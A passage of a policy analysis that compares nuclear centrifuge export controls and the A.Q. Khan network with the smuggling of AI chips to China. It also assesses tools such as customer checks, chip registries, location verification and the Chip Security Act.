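Modern machine tools did not make up for inexperience. Iraqi workers left windows open and let sand into the equipment, and Iranian technicians tracked mud into the plant at Natanz and handled parts with bare hands. Albright and colleagues also did not think a state could avoid smuggling by choosing a simple centrifuge design. A plant may need twenty times as many of the simplest centrifuges as of a more advanced type, along with far more pumps and valves, because each one does so little enrichment.

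This record shows that many states bought abroad, but not that all of them had to. Albright and colleagues acknowledge that some countries bought items they could have made, because the foreign product was cheaper, quicker to get or more reliable. They also estimated that a state with capable engineers but no designs would need about ten years to build a working plant, and that one with drawings and experienced staff would need seven to ten. By these estimates, stolen knowledge saves about three years at most. Both estimates assume that the state can buy or make the parts, so they do not show how long it would take if it could buy nothing.

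Sources disagree partly because they define success differently. The MIT News interviewer names Sweden among the countries that developed the technology independently, while Albright and colleagues count Sweden's programme as a failure. A programme can master the principles without producing a machine suitable for use in a plant.

Foreign help is just as hard to define. Gernot Zippe, one of the engineers the Soviet Union had captured, later worked on centrifuges at the University of Virginia and in West Germany. Albright and colleagues count both as cases in which an experienced person shortened the work. But Zippe also described the machine in an unclassified American report in 1960, and British engineers built on that report. A team that learned from it had foreign help that export licensing could not have stopped.

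Slow progress may also reflect a lack of interest. Albright and colleagues cite Australia, which took years to produce a working programme. But the Australian project started with two engineers and employed at most six researchers in its first three years, fewer than a government that badly wanted a bomb would have hired.

Albright and colleagues disagree with Kemp mainly about poorer states, and less about industrialised ones. They expected South Korea, Turkey and South Africa to be able to make most of a centrifuge plant themselves, while still buying some items abroad to save time.

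### Miller on the threat of sanctions

Besides controlling the supply of goods, governments can impose economic and political penalties. In *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014), the political scientist Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s, when American laws made the threat credible, such sanctions had failed to halt nuclear weapons programmes already under way but had deterred other states from starting one.

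The success is hard to see because of a selection effect. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb and the threat of sanctions dissuades eight. The other two go ahead because they care least about American trade or want the weapon most, and sanctions then fail to change their minds. Anyone who studied only the sanctions imposed would count two failures and miss the eight successes.

Miller later took a somewhat more hopeful view of programmes already under way. Miller's 2018 book, *Stopping the Bomb*, uses the cases of Taiwan, Pakistan, Iran and France to examine how the United States can make governments reverse such programmes. Competing American priorities had long limited the pressure on Pakistan over Khan.

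Threats are also less effective if governments that comply are still punished. CNAS (2019) warned that the United States had kept punishing Iraq, North Korea, Iran and Libya even when they took steps to limit their nuclear programmes, which gave other governments less reason to limit theirs.

Miller's findings contradict Kemp's less directly than Albright's do. Miller and Kemp both think that a government's motives decide the outcome, and the threat of sanctions affects those motives, not the supply of parts. Interdiction may still help, because a seized shipment can give other governments the evidence they need to impose sanctions.

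### What the arguments predict for chips

Kemp's argument depends on his observation that "the technologies needed to make nuclear weapons have remained static", but AI chips keep improving. Chinese factories may learn to make a chip as good as the 2022 H100, just as other states learned to make 1960s centrifuges, but by then American companies will be using something much faster. His argument is therefore a reason to expect that China will eventually replace any particular chip it cannot buy, but not that it will catch up.

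Albright's evidence suggests that smuggling and domestic production can continue side by side. A company may prefer a diverted Nvidia server to a Chinese one because it is faster or already runs the company's software. China made a similar choice about centrifuges in the 1990s, when it dropped its own programme and bought machines from Russia. This preference for better foreign equipment is also an argument for licensed sales of the H200, since a Chinese company that can buy a good foreign chip has less reason to pay for a worse domestic one while its makers improve it.

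If Miller's findings apply, threats will do little to change the Chinese government's plans, because its effort to build a chip industry is well under way. Threats may work better on a server maker in Taiwan or a data centre owner in Malaysia, who could lose access to American chips altogether. The selection effect applies here too, because prosecutors' files leave out the companies that turned the business down, and nobody else keeps a list of them.

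Advanced chips are harder to make than centrifuges. Kemp studied twenty countries that had worked on centrifuges, but in 2023 only TSMC of Taiwan, Samsung of South Korea and Intel of the United States made the most advanced logic chips, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. Export rules also keep China from getting the Dutch company ASML's most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light to print circuits on silicon.

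Published views of China's progress in chipmaking differ widely. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, from April 2026, cites two analysts, Shrivastava, who describes Chinese manufacturing as "generations behind" in important areas, and Cheung, who reports domestic chips approaching parity with recent Western designs. They may both be right, because a factory with older equipment can make some chips that compare well with Nvidia's, but at high cost and with so many defects that total output stays low.

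Epoch AI's estimates suggest that Chinese-made chips supplied less than about two-thirds of the computing power inside China at the end of 2025. Its median estimate is that smuggled chips supplied about a third, and the rest, about 1.3 million H100-equivalents, included legal imports as well as Chinese-made chips. The upper limit on the Chinese-made share rises to about four-fifths with Epoch's lowest estimate of smuggling and falls below half with its highest.

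Prices are the best recent evidence on how well Chinese chips can replace American ones. In November 2026, 24 Chasa reported asking prices for B300 servers of up to about five times the American price. Few buyers would consider paying that much if they could readily get a Chinese server that did the same work. But the premium does not show whether Chinese chips are too slow, too scarce or too hard to use with existing software.

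Controls may speed up Chinese chip production. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites a game-theoretic model by Yoon and colleagues in which very strict controls encourage the rival to innovate and very loose ones let smuggling persist. The model shows how this trade-off could work but does not identify the best level of strictness. In the nuclear case, Kemp likewise observed that controls push states towards developing their own centrifuges.

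### How long the goods stay useful

A delay matters more if the goods lose value while the buyer waits. Centrifuges lose value slowly. Albright and colleagues write that early Soviet machines lasted about 20 years, and Khan sold Iran machines that Pakistan had already used. A state that gets its centrifuges two years late can still make the same weapon. The delay gives other governments two more years for diplomacy, but beyond the lost time it does the programme little harm.

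AI chips keep working for years too, but they lose ground against newer ones. Suppose a company has enough chips to complete the largest training run of the day in 100 days. If the largest runs grow by a factor of g every year, then after t years the same chips would need

100 × gᵗ days

to complete the largest run of that time. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* reports that the computing used to train leading systems has doubled about every six months, which makes g equal to 4. After two years, the company would need 1,600 days, or more than four years. With Epoch AI's figure of fivefold growth a year for large language models, it would need 2,500 days, or nearly seven years. A buyer whose chips arrive two years late would therefore need 16 to 25 times as many to compete with the leaders.

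This calculation applies only to the largest runs, and growth that fast may not last. Older chips also remain useful for running models and training smaller ones. The Tampa defendants allegedly still had buyers for the A100s they shipped to China in late 2024, more than four years after Nvidia introduced the chip. American policy on H100s changed more quickly, from a presumption of denial in October 2022 to case-by-case review in January 2026, although officials justified the change partly by the benefits of selling American technology.

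The value of a delay also depends on what a government fears. Controls can remain useful to a government that wants to stay ahead, as long as officials keep restricting the newest chips. But if it wants to keep others from training a model with a particular dangerous ability, that ability is a fixed target and Kemp's argument applies again. Sastry and colleagues acknowledge in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that developers can reach a given level of performance with less and cheaper computing power each year. A buyer who cannot get enough chips today may therefore need far fewer in three years.

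### What late discovery can still prevent

Khan's network sold to Iran in 1987, but governments did not publicly stop a shipment until October 2003, 16 years later. The interval is even longer if the network's sales began in the mid-1980s, as the Independent Institute, an American think tank, says in its account of a dossier by the International Institute for Strategic Studies. In the chip cases, the time from the first known sales to public charges or a guilty plea ranges from about one year for Hao Global to about three for Greg Lui.

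These figures may overstate how much faster investigators have become. The chip controls began in October 2022, so no case can yet be much more than four years old, and the best-hidden schemes have not reached court. American intelligence had partly penetrated Khan's network by 2000, three years before the seizure. Even if the chip figures are typical, one to three years is a large part of the time a chip is useful for the largest training runs, just as 16 years is a large part of a centrifuge's working life.

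Libya's order for advanced centrifuges is a closer comparison because about three years passed between the order and the seizure, as in the slowest chip case. In that time Libya completed no centrifuges from the parts it received, whereas a company with working servers could complete ten 100-day training runs.

Seizing the chips after a company has trained a model does not undo the training. The model is a file that its owner can copy to another country or publish for anyone to download. Enriched uranium also outlasts the plant that made it, but inspectors can weigh it and take it away. Officers who find the chips in the first few weeks could prevent a training run, but if they find them two years later, they mostly affect the next one.

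Delay is still useful, because the company needs chips to run its model for customers and its lead will fade unless it trains a successor. A prosecution can close a supply route and frighten other intermediaries, but the nuclear cases suggest that buyers find replacements. According to the Independent Institute, the dossier's assessment was that Iran had built a purchasing network at least as large as Khan's, and that some of Khan's associates had escaped the police and could return to business.

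### Published comparisons of AI and nuclear control

Most writers who compare AI with nuclear control focus on treaties and inspections. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023), one of the more hopeful comparisons, argues that with enough preparation, the foreseeable problems of verifying a treaty on large-scale AI training would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed. AI inspectors, like nuclear inspectors, would have to check companies as well as governments, protect secrets and track dual-use items across a whole country.

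Baker bases his optimism on the history of nuclear non-proliferation treaties, arms limits agreed between Washington and Moscow, and test bans. The strongest monitoring system for each kind of agreement has had no known major failure. Weaker early systems did fail, notably when IAEA inspectors concentrated on declared facilities and repeatedly missed secret ones. A similar weakness appeared in the Super Micro case, where auditors and a government inspector allegedly went to the storage sites they had been told about and found dummy servers.

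The record of known violations omits any that nobody detected. Baker also firmly requires that engineers first develop a secure and affordable way to check chips without exposing their owners' data, and that governments set up a limited inspection system they can expand later. He concedes that states probably care less about AI security than about nuclear weapons, and so would accept less cost and intrusion. Most importantly, the inspectors he describes work in countries that have signed a treaty, whereas China has not agreed to the American chip controls and has no duty to let anyone check compliance with them.

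*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* makes a broader case for regulating AI through chips. Governments can detect large data centres, deny chips to particular buyers and measure computing power, none of which is easy with algorithms or data. Sastry and colleagues warn that these powers could threaten privacy and commercial secrets, and could be misused by a corrupt or oppressive government. This problem is milder for nuclear inspectors, because few people outside the industry handle uranium, whereas businesses and universities use AI chips for ordinary work.

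Chips also leave no radioactive trace like the uranium particles found on Libyan equipment. Their electricity use is visible, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* notes that power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from other computing, such as climate simulation. Nuclear inspectors have less of an advantage at a distance. Kemp writes that secret centrifuge programmes are enormously difficult to detect, and particles help little until inspectors know where to take a sample.

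*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* calls the comparison with the IAEA "instructive but imperfect". The agency works with the consent of the states it inspects and cannot switch off a reactor from abroad, whereas some proposals would let a manufacturer or foreign government disable chips remotely. Countries that import chips are likely to resist giving anyone that power. The paper does borrow the nuclear idea that equipment need not be tamper-proof if tampering leaves evidence an inspector can find.

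Time is the larger difficulty because nuclear controls took decades to develop. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect in 1970, but the dual-use list followed only in 1992, and the Security Council did not require all states to control such exports until 2004. According to Baker, each of the strongest nuclear monitoring systems grew out of a weaker one, and only Iraq's near success in building a bomb persuaded governments to strengthen inspections. Centrifuge technology changed slowly enough for officials to learn from such failures.

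*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate that chip companies would need 18 months to four years to build secure controls into their products, and another four years for enough of those products to come into use, for a total of five and a half to eight years. Governments could require such controls now because so few companies make advanced chips. If Chinese factories can supply the same market before those products are widely used, buyers who object will be able to choose chips without the controls.

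## Tools for tracing and stopping diverted goods

A seizure achieves less the later it comes, so governments have looked for ways to find false buyers earlier. They built most of the nuclear tools around the time A.Q. Khan's network was exposed, and several now have counterparts for AI chips. Albright, Brannan and Stricker compare such tools to lines of defence in *Detecting and Disrupting Illicit Nuclear Trade after A.Q. Khan*. The first lines include trade controls, inspections and watchful companies, and the last line consists of interdictions, intelligence operations and military attacks. They warn that too many past successes depended on the last line. They also write that the share of nuclear purchasing operations any tool stops can't be calculated, because nobody knows how many exist.

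### Searching ships and cargo

President George W. Bush announced the Proliferation Security Initiative in May 2003. Its members promise to stop shipments of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, missiles and related goods. It has no treaty, headquarters or staff. Governments endorse a short statement of principles, under which they share intelligence, search suspect ships in their own ports and consider letting other members board ships that fly their flag. More than 100 governments have endorsed it, but China and Pakistan have not.

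The Proliferation Security Initiative gives officers no new legal powers, so they still need the consent of the port or flag state. They also need a tip about which ship to search. Bush administration officials credited the initiative with the seizure of centrifuge parts from the ship BBC China, a month after members agreed on its principles. John Wolf, an assistant secretary of state at the time, later described that operation as separate from the initiative. The seizure shows that shared intelligence and a cooperative port can stop a shipment, but Germany, Italy, Britain and the United States might have done the same without the initiative. Governments have published few later cases, so there is little public evidence of its effect.

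No similar agreement covers AI chips. Most governments have no law against sending chips to China, and Chinese port authorities would be unlikely to help intercept them. This leaves interdiction to national officers, such as the Taiwanese customs staff who stopped 56 Super Micro servers.

### Rules for transit countries

The Khan network moved goods through transit countries with weak regulations. The UN Security Council responded in April 2004 with Resolution 1540, which requires every member state to control the export, transit, transshipment and re-export of goods related to weapons of mass destruction. A committee collects reports from governments and arranges help for those that need to write new laws, but it cannot punish a government that does little.

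The resolution's clearest effect is on national law. The United Arab Emirates passed an export control law in 2007, and Malaysia passed its Strategic Trade Act in 2010. Dubai customs officers impounded the Finnish frequency converter in 2011, but one case is not enough to show that the 2007 law was the reason. Pegasus also kept supplying Pakistani buyers from the Emirates for another decade.

Malaysia's law now applies to chips as well. In July 2025 the government used the law's catch-all provision to require a permit and 30 days' notice for exports and transshipments of high-performance American AI chips. The Vanguard USA reported in November 2026 that the country's trade minister had said data centres would have to disclose their chip imports and power use.

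The United States applied its own pressure that month through the new licence requirement for Malaysia and four other countries. The five countries present "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion", according to the rule as quoted by The Vanguard USA, although the Bureau of Industry and Security mentioned only remote access in its press release. The requirement covers transfers within each country as well as shipments to it, according to A&O Shearman's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2026), so a sale between two companies in Malaysia may need an American licence. The Secretary of Commerce can add more countries after consulting other senior officials. Suppliers that use the exemption for American-owned recipients must report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

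Licensing officers will consider how effective a country's export controls are and how well it cooperates with the bureau, according to Asianet Newsable's *US Tightens Restrictions On Remote Access To Advanced AI Computing Power*. The Commerce Department may also propose import restrictions against countries that tolerate evasion. Malaysia's government therefore has a commercial reason to enforce the chip rules, whereas Resolution 1540 relied on a legal duty with no fixed penalty.

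It is too early to know whether the rule reduces diversion. An Iranian agent moved part of a valve order out of Germany when officials there became more careful, and chip buyers may likewise declare their purchases in countries that are not on the list. In the Taiwanese case, prosecutors found that servers had travelled through Japan, which is not one of the five listed countries.

### Catch-all controls and customer checks

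Governments used catch-all controls in most of the Iranian cases in the UN panel's 2014 report, which is the strongest public evidence that any post-Khan tool stopped sales. These controls let officials act on a warning and give honest exporters a reason to ask questions, but the warning has to come from elsewhere, and in those cases it came from intelligence.

Liability under the chip rules also depends on what the seller knows. According to *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026), American law doesn't hold Nvidia and the server makers responsible for what happens after a reseller takes over the goods unless they know of a plan to divert them. Warning signs in an order create a duty to ask, so a seller cannot escape liability by avoiding the facts. Resellers, including foreign ones, are liable under the same rules, though American officials may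 need another government's help to see their records or arrest anyone.

The November 2026 rule puts more of the burden on suppliers, who must keep records of how a foreign data centre checks its customers, including whether Chinese or other restricted owners control them. The National Law Review describes a data centre's refusal to provide this information as a red flag that the supplier must resolve before shipping anything. Katten goes further, advising clients that the supplier is then presumed to know of a forbidden use, which can also stop the sale.

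Avellar and Grunewald recommend more thorough checks for risky customers, using company registers and other public records to find hidden owners. The Wisconsin Project exposed the links between Pegasus and NESTACC in much the same way. A cheaper check is to compare the declared use with the customer's normal business, which would have raised questions about Janford Realtor, whose name suggests a real estate company. Avellar and Grunewald rate the ownership check as moderately effective and the business comparison as less effective, with a rating of low. These ratings are their own judgements and have not been tested against a known set of smugglers.

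Customer checks also become harder as goods move down the supply chain. Nvidia's few major distributors include TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, but below them are many small resellers around the world. Even if Nvidia inspected every distributor's records, it might still not know who a reseller's customers are.

### Inspections and the bureau's resources

Avellar and Grunewald suggest that inspectors catch dummy servers like those in the Super Micro case by confirming their guides' identities, examining labels for tampering and checking that the equipment works. A stronger test is to switch on a sample of chips and verify each one's identity using a secret key stored in its hardware, which a plastic replica with a copied serial number would lack.

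Inspectors also need to know which chips should be in the building. The United States used to require foreign data centres approved under its Data Center Validated End User programme to keep inventory logs and report twice a year. The November 2026 rule abolished the programme, according to Katten and Holland & Knight. Officials can still use licence applications and export filings, but these record what a customer has received, and nobody has to update them when a chip leaves.

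Remote video inspections would cost less than visits. The IAEA already uses cameras in sealed containers that reveal any tampering, so it can review the pictures without keeping an inspector on site. At a data centre, an auditor could direct an employee with a camera to unexpected racks, or ask them to hold up a particular code. Avellar and Grunewald rate video as less effective than a visit because AI tools can now fake convincing footage in real time.

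The bureau has few people for this work. Its annual budget was about $191 million in 2024 and 2025, it has several hundred employees, and at the start of 2025 a single export control officer covered all of Southeast Asia and Australia. The Trump administration has requested $450 million for the 2027 fiscal year, which is less than a fifth of what Company-1 alone spent on Super Micro servers. Avellar and Grunewald doubt that the increase would be enough. They describe the bureau's technology as outdated and propose that the bureau accredit private auditors, though no system for this exists yet. Private auditors could visit more sites, but a company that chooses and pays its own auditor may look for a lenient one.

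### Reports from suppliers and insiders

Exporters are the first to see suspicious orders, including those they refuse. After the Khan network was exposed, the IAEA set up a unit to study nuclear trade, and some governments encouraged companies to share suspicious enquiries voluntarily. A single enquiry may mean little to the company that receives it, but similar enquiries to several manufacturers can reveal what a secret programme is trying to buy.

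There is little public evidence of how many sales this has stopped, because neither the companies nor the agency publishes the enquiries. No supplier's report is known to have started a Pakistani or Iranian case, though 2CRSi's report about a customer may have helped start a chip case.

Employees may know things that their companies don't report. The Stop Stealing Our Chips Act, which Senators Mike Rounds and Mark Warner introduced in 2025, would create a programme at the Bureau of Industry and Security to reward whistleblowers. The programme would pay them 10 to 30 per cent of the fines collected because of their information, much as the US financial markets regulator already does. The bill is not one of the three chip measures that congressional leaders cleared for the annual defence bill in December 2026.

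Informants gave early warnings about both Khan and Asher Karni, and they have a better record than most of the technical tools. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, also consider whistleblower programmes likely to be effective, partly because insiders can report on many kinds of activity. Protection might have helped Frits Veerman more than a reward, since he lost his job after warning his employer about Khan.

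A share of the fine pays out only if the government collects the fine. A front company may have no assets when investigators find it, and its owners may live beyond the reach of American courts. The incentive to report is therefore likely to be strongest for employees of established server makers, freight firms and data centres, which have money to pay a fine.

### Chip registries and random return requests

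A registry would list the serial number, owner and approved location of each controlled chip. The United States doesn't have one. Centrifuge parts never had a worldwide registry either, and so many workshops made them that one would have been hard to maintain. The designers of advanced AI chips, however, already give every chip its own identity.

Avellar and Grunewald propose that the bureau pick serial numbers at random from such a list and give the owners 24 to 48 hours to send those chips to a nearby American embassy or trade office. The short deadline would leave little time to bring a chip back from another country. Staff would check that each chip was genuine and return it, and the bureau could lend the owner a replacement in the meantime.

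A small sample can reveal a large diversion. If a share f of a customer's chips is missing and officials request n chips at random, the chance that they ask for at least one missing chip is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

Thirty requests give a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one missing chip if a tenth of the chips are missing, but only a 26 per cent chance if one in a hundred is. In the Super Micro case, prosecutors say most of the servers had gone to China, so a few requests would probably have been enough.

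Data centres already replace faulty chips, so occasional requests would add little to their work. At one American supercomputing centre, technicians replaced about 0.45 per cent of 1,056 A100s and H100s a year. Governments would have a harder task. Embassies would need secure storage and staff who can recognise counterfeits, and the registry would miss many resales unless other countries helped to update it. Avellar and Grunewald suggest starting in a few places where diversion is more likely, such as Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand.

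### How location verification works

Location verification would check where a chip is by exchanging messages with it, rather than through an embassy visit. A company or government keeps a trusted server, often called a landmark, at a known place. The landmark sends the chip a challenge, such as a random number, which the chip signs with its secret key and sends back. The landmark then checks the signature and measures how long the exchange took. Because the number is random, nobody can prepare the reply in advance, and the signature shows which chip's key produced it.

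No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. If the round trip takes t milliseconds, the chip's greatest possible distance from the landmark, in kilometres, is

d = 300 × t / 2

Dividing by two accounts for the journey in both directions, so a 10-millisecond round trip means the distance is at most about 1,500 kilometres. The true distance is usually shorter because light travels about a third more slowly through optical fibre, cables rarely follow a straight line, and the equipment takes time to process the message.

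Suppose the landmark is in Singapore. The nearest part of China's Hainan province is almost 2,000 kilometres away, so a genuine reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip isn't in Hainan or on the Chinese mainland. If the reply takes 20 milliseconds, the chip could be up to 3,000 kilometres away, so it could be in southern China, or in Kuala Lumpur on a slow connection. A late reply gives officials a reason to ask for another check or send an inspector, but it doesn't prove diversion.

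The landmark has to be fairly close to the chip. A landmark in Bangkok, only about 830 kilometres from the Chinese border, would need a reply within roughly five milliseconds to rule out China. Avellar and Grunewald therefore recommend a dense network of landmarks near countries with a high risk of diversion.

### Tests, Nvidia's software and costs

According to Avellar and Grunewald, researchers have built a rudimentary tracing system for the H100 that times the chip's replies, and Nvidia has confirmed that it is developing one based on the same principle. Nvidia's version would reportedly appear first on Blackwell chips. The prototype shows that timing a chip's replies is possible, but not how the system would perform with hundreds of thousands of chips and owners who want to deceive it.

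In December 2025 Nvidia introduced Fleet Intelligence, optional software that lets customers monitor their chips across several data centres. According to Infobae's *Nvidia dijo en privado a un congresista que sí puede rastrear sus* (2026), which summarises an MIT Technology Review report, Nvidia told Reuters that the software could show which country a chip was in but did not say whether it would help against smuggling. The software can help an honest owner find misplaced equipment, but a smuggler can decline to install it.

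The cost appears modest. Avellar and Grunewald cite estimates of less than $1 million to develop the chip's built-in software and between $2.5 million and $12.5 million a year to run the landmarks. For comparison, $12.5 million would buy about 45 servers at the price in Greg Lui's purchase order. The estimates don't include the cost of investigating chips that fail the check, which could be considerable if many ordinary connections are slow. Infobae reports that the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a research group at Georgetown University, found this method cheaper than inspections or company declarations.

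The check works only after someone has installed a chip and connected it to a network, so it cannot track a server that is still in its crate. This gap is serious because diversion often happens between the factory and the declared data centre. Still, if none of Company-1's servers had answered a challenge months after delivery, officials would have had a reason to visit before anyone set up the dummies.

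### Objections to tracking chips

The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, opposed a legal requirement for chip tracking in March 2026, calling the proposed mandates "new, untested, and potentially infeasible", according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026). Representative Bill Foster, a sponsor of the legislation, recalled that Nvidia's representatives had privately told him the company could track its chips. Foster has an interest in saying so and has nothing in writing, and Nvidia has not confirmed his account. The H100 prototype and Nvidia's own development work are better evidence that the basic method is feasible, though the association is right that nobody has tested it on a large scale.

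Security is a harder problem. Nvidia argued publicly in 2025 that hidden controls in chips would give hackers and hostile governments a way in. A location check doesn't need a way to switch off the chip, which removes the most dangerous possibility, but it does add software that must communicate with an outside server. Scher and Thiergart consider the chips' secret keys the main weakness, because anyone who extracted a chip's key could make another machine answer in its place. They doubt that current chips are protected well enough against a determined government.

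The method intrudes less on privacy than an inspection does. A landmark measures roughly how far away a chip is and collects nothing about what its owner is computing. But several landmarks together would locate the chip more precisely, and a registry would record how many chips each company owns, which cloud companies usually keep secret. Foreign governments may not trust American assurances about either. China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia in July 2025 to explain possible security risks in the H20, citing American proposals to track chips. Similar suspicion elsewhere could persuade some buyers to choose Chinese chips.

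Avellar and Grunewald think manufacturers could add the check to older chips through a software update, and the H100 prototype supports this view for that model. Scher and Thiergart, however, expected the check to require new chips or an extra processor attached to existing ones. Even if an update is possible, nobody who holds a smuggled chip in China has a reason to install it, so the check probably can't be used on chips already smuggled there.

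Nvidia has also questioned whether the problem is large enough to justify the effort. In October 2026 it called the diversion that authorities and journalists had found insignificant compared with China's existing computing capacity. That comparison partly reflects how little investigators have found. Epoch AI, which tries to include the chips they missed, estimates that diverted chips make up about a third of the computing power in China.

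### The Chip Security Act in Congress

Members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act in May 2025. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it unanimously in March 2026, but Congress did not pass it that month.

Its sponsors then tried to attach it to the National Defense Authorization Act, the annual defence bill. By mid-October, the full House and the Senate Armed Services Committee had each passed a version (Cooper and Burke, 2026, *Important Asia Provisions in the House and Senate 2027 National Defense Authorization*). The Senate version contained the Chip Security Act, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026).

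Eastland reports in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* that in early December the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee gave the last approval needed to include the Act in the final defence package. Her sources said the text had changed little. Both chambers still had to pass the package and the president had to sign it before the Act became law. Its chances were good, because Congress has passed a defence bill every year for half a century.

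The committee's version of the Chip Security Act gives the Commerce Department one year to require a "chip security mechanism" that can reliably show whether an exported chip has been diverted. The department could choose the mechanism, and either location verification or periodic inspections would qualify. Rehman (2026) objects in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that "periodic" visits need not be unannounced, so a company could prepare for them. Rehman claims no legal expertise, but the dummy servers in the Super Micro case show that the concern is realistic.

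The requirement applies to chip exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country, so it would not obviously reach a chip that is already installed abroad and stays with its owner. It also would not let anyone disable a diverted chip. Foster plans to propose a stricter law in 2027 that would require advanced chips to have an operating licence and verify it before connecting.

### Which tools can follow pooled chips

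Searching only for large buildings may miss part of a training run that is split across sites. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips more than data centres. They warn that a large training run could be split across sites with about 5,000 chips each, and that inspectors might have to monitor even fairly small sites.

| Tool | What it follows | Usefulness against pooled chips |
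|---|---|---|
| Cargo searches | Shipments | Removes some servers, but the others still work |
| Licences for transit countries | Sales | Applies to chips bought for small sites as well as large ones |
| Customer checks | People and companies | Can connect separate orders if suppliers share names and owners |
| Whistleblower rewards | People | More sites mean more potential witnesses |
| Registry and return requests | Individual chips | Work at a site of any size if the host country cooperates |
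| Location verification | Individual chips | Works at a site of any size, but does not show who is using the chip |
| On-site and video inspections | Known sites | Become expensive when there are many small sites |
| Disclosure of power use | Sites | Best at finding large sites; small ones look like ordinary businesses |
| Remote-access rule | A customer group's use of linked sites | Adds linked sites together, if someone knows they are linked |

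Only the remote-access rule was written with networks of data centres in mind. Morrison Foerster explain that sites count as linked if they share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The threshold of about 750 H100s is well below the 5,000 chips in Scher and Thiergart's example. The rule still applies after a sale, so a data centre that later takes on a large Chinese customer may need a licence for chips it already has. Existing providers have 90 days from 19 November to get a licence.

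Enforcement will depend heavily on customer records, because the cables and buildings look the same whoever rents the chips. The rule may also face a legal challenge. WilmerHale notes that the bureau had supported a bill to extend its authority to remote access, apparently because it thought it needed one. If a court agreed that current law doesn't give the bureau this authority, officials could still license physical shipments but would lose their main control over rented chips.

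Limiting the connections between chips would address pooling more directly. Scher and Thiergart describe a group of 128 chips with fast links to one another but a very slow link to the outside. The group could answer users' questions, which requires little data transfer, but could not efficiently exchange training updates with other groups. Inspectors would have to visit and monitor the equipment to make sure nobody added a faster cable, so the method suits a treaty between cooperating governments better than a search for smuggled servers. The permitted speed might also have to fall as training methods come to need less communication.

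Chip tracking and customer checks catch different kinds of evasion. If an owner sends a registered chip from Malaysia to China, a return request or location check may reveal that it is missing. If the chip stays in Malaysia but is used in a training run for a Chinese company, it will pass both checks, and officials will have to learn about the customer from the data centre's records or from someone who works there.
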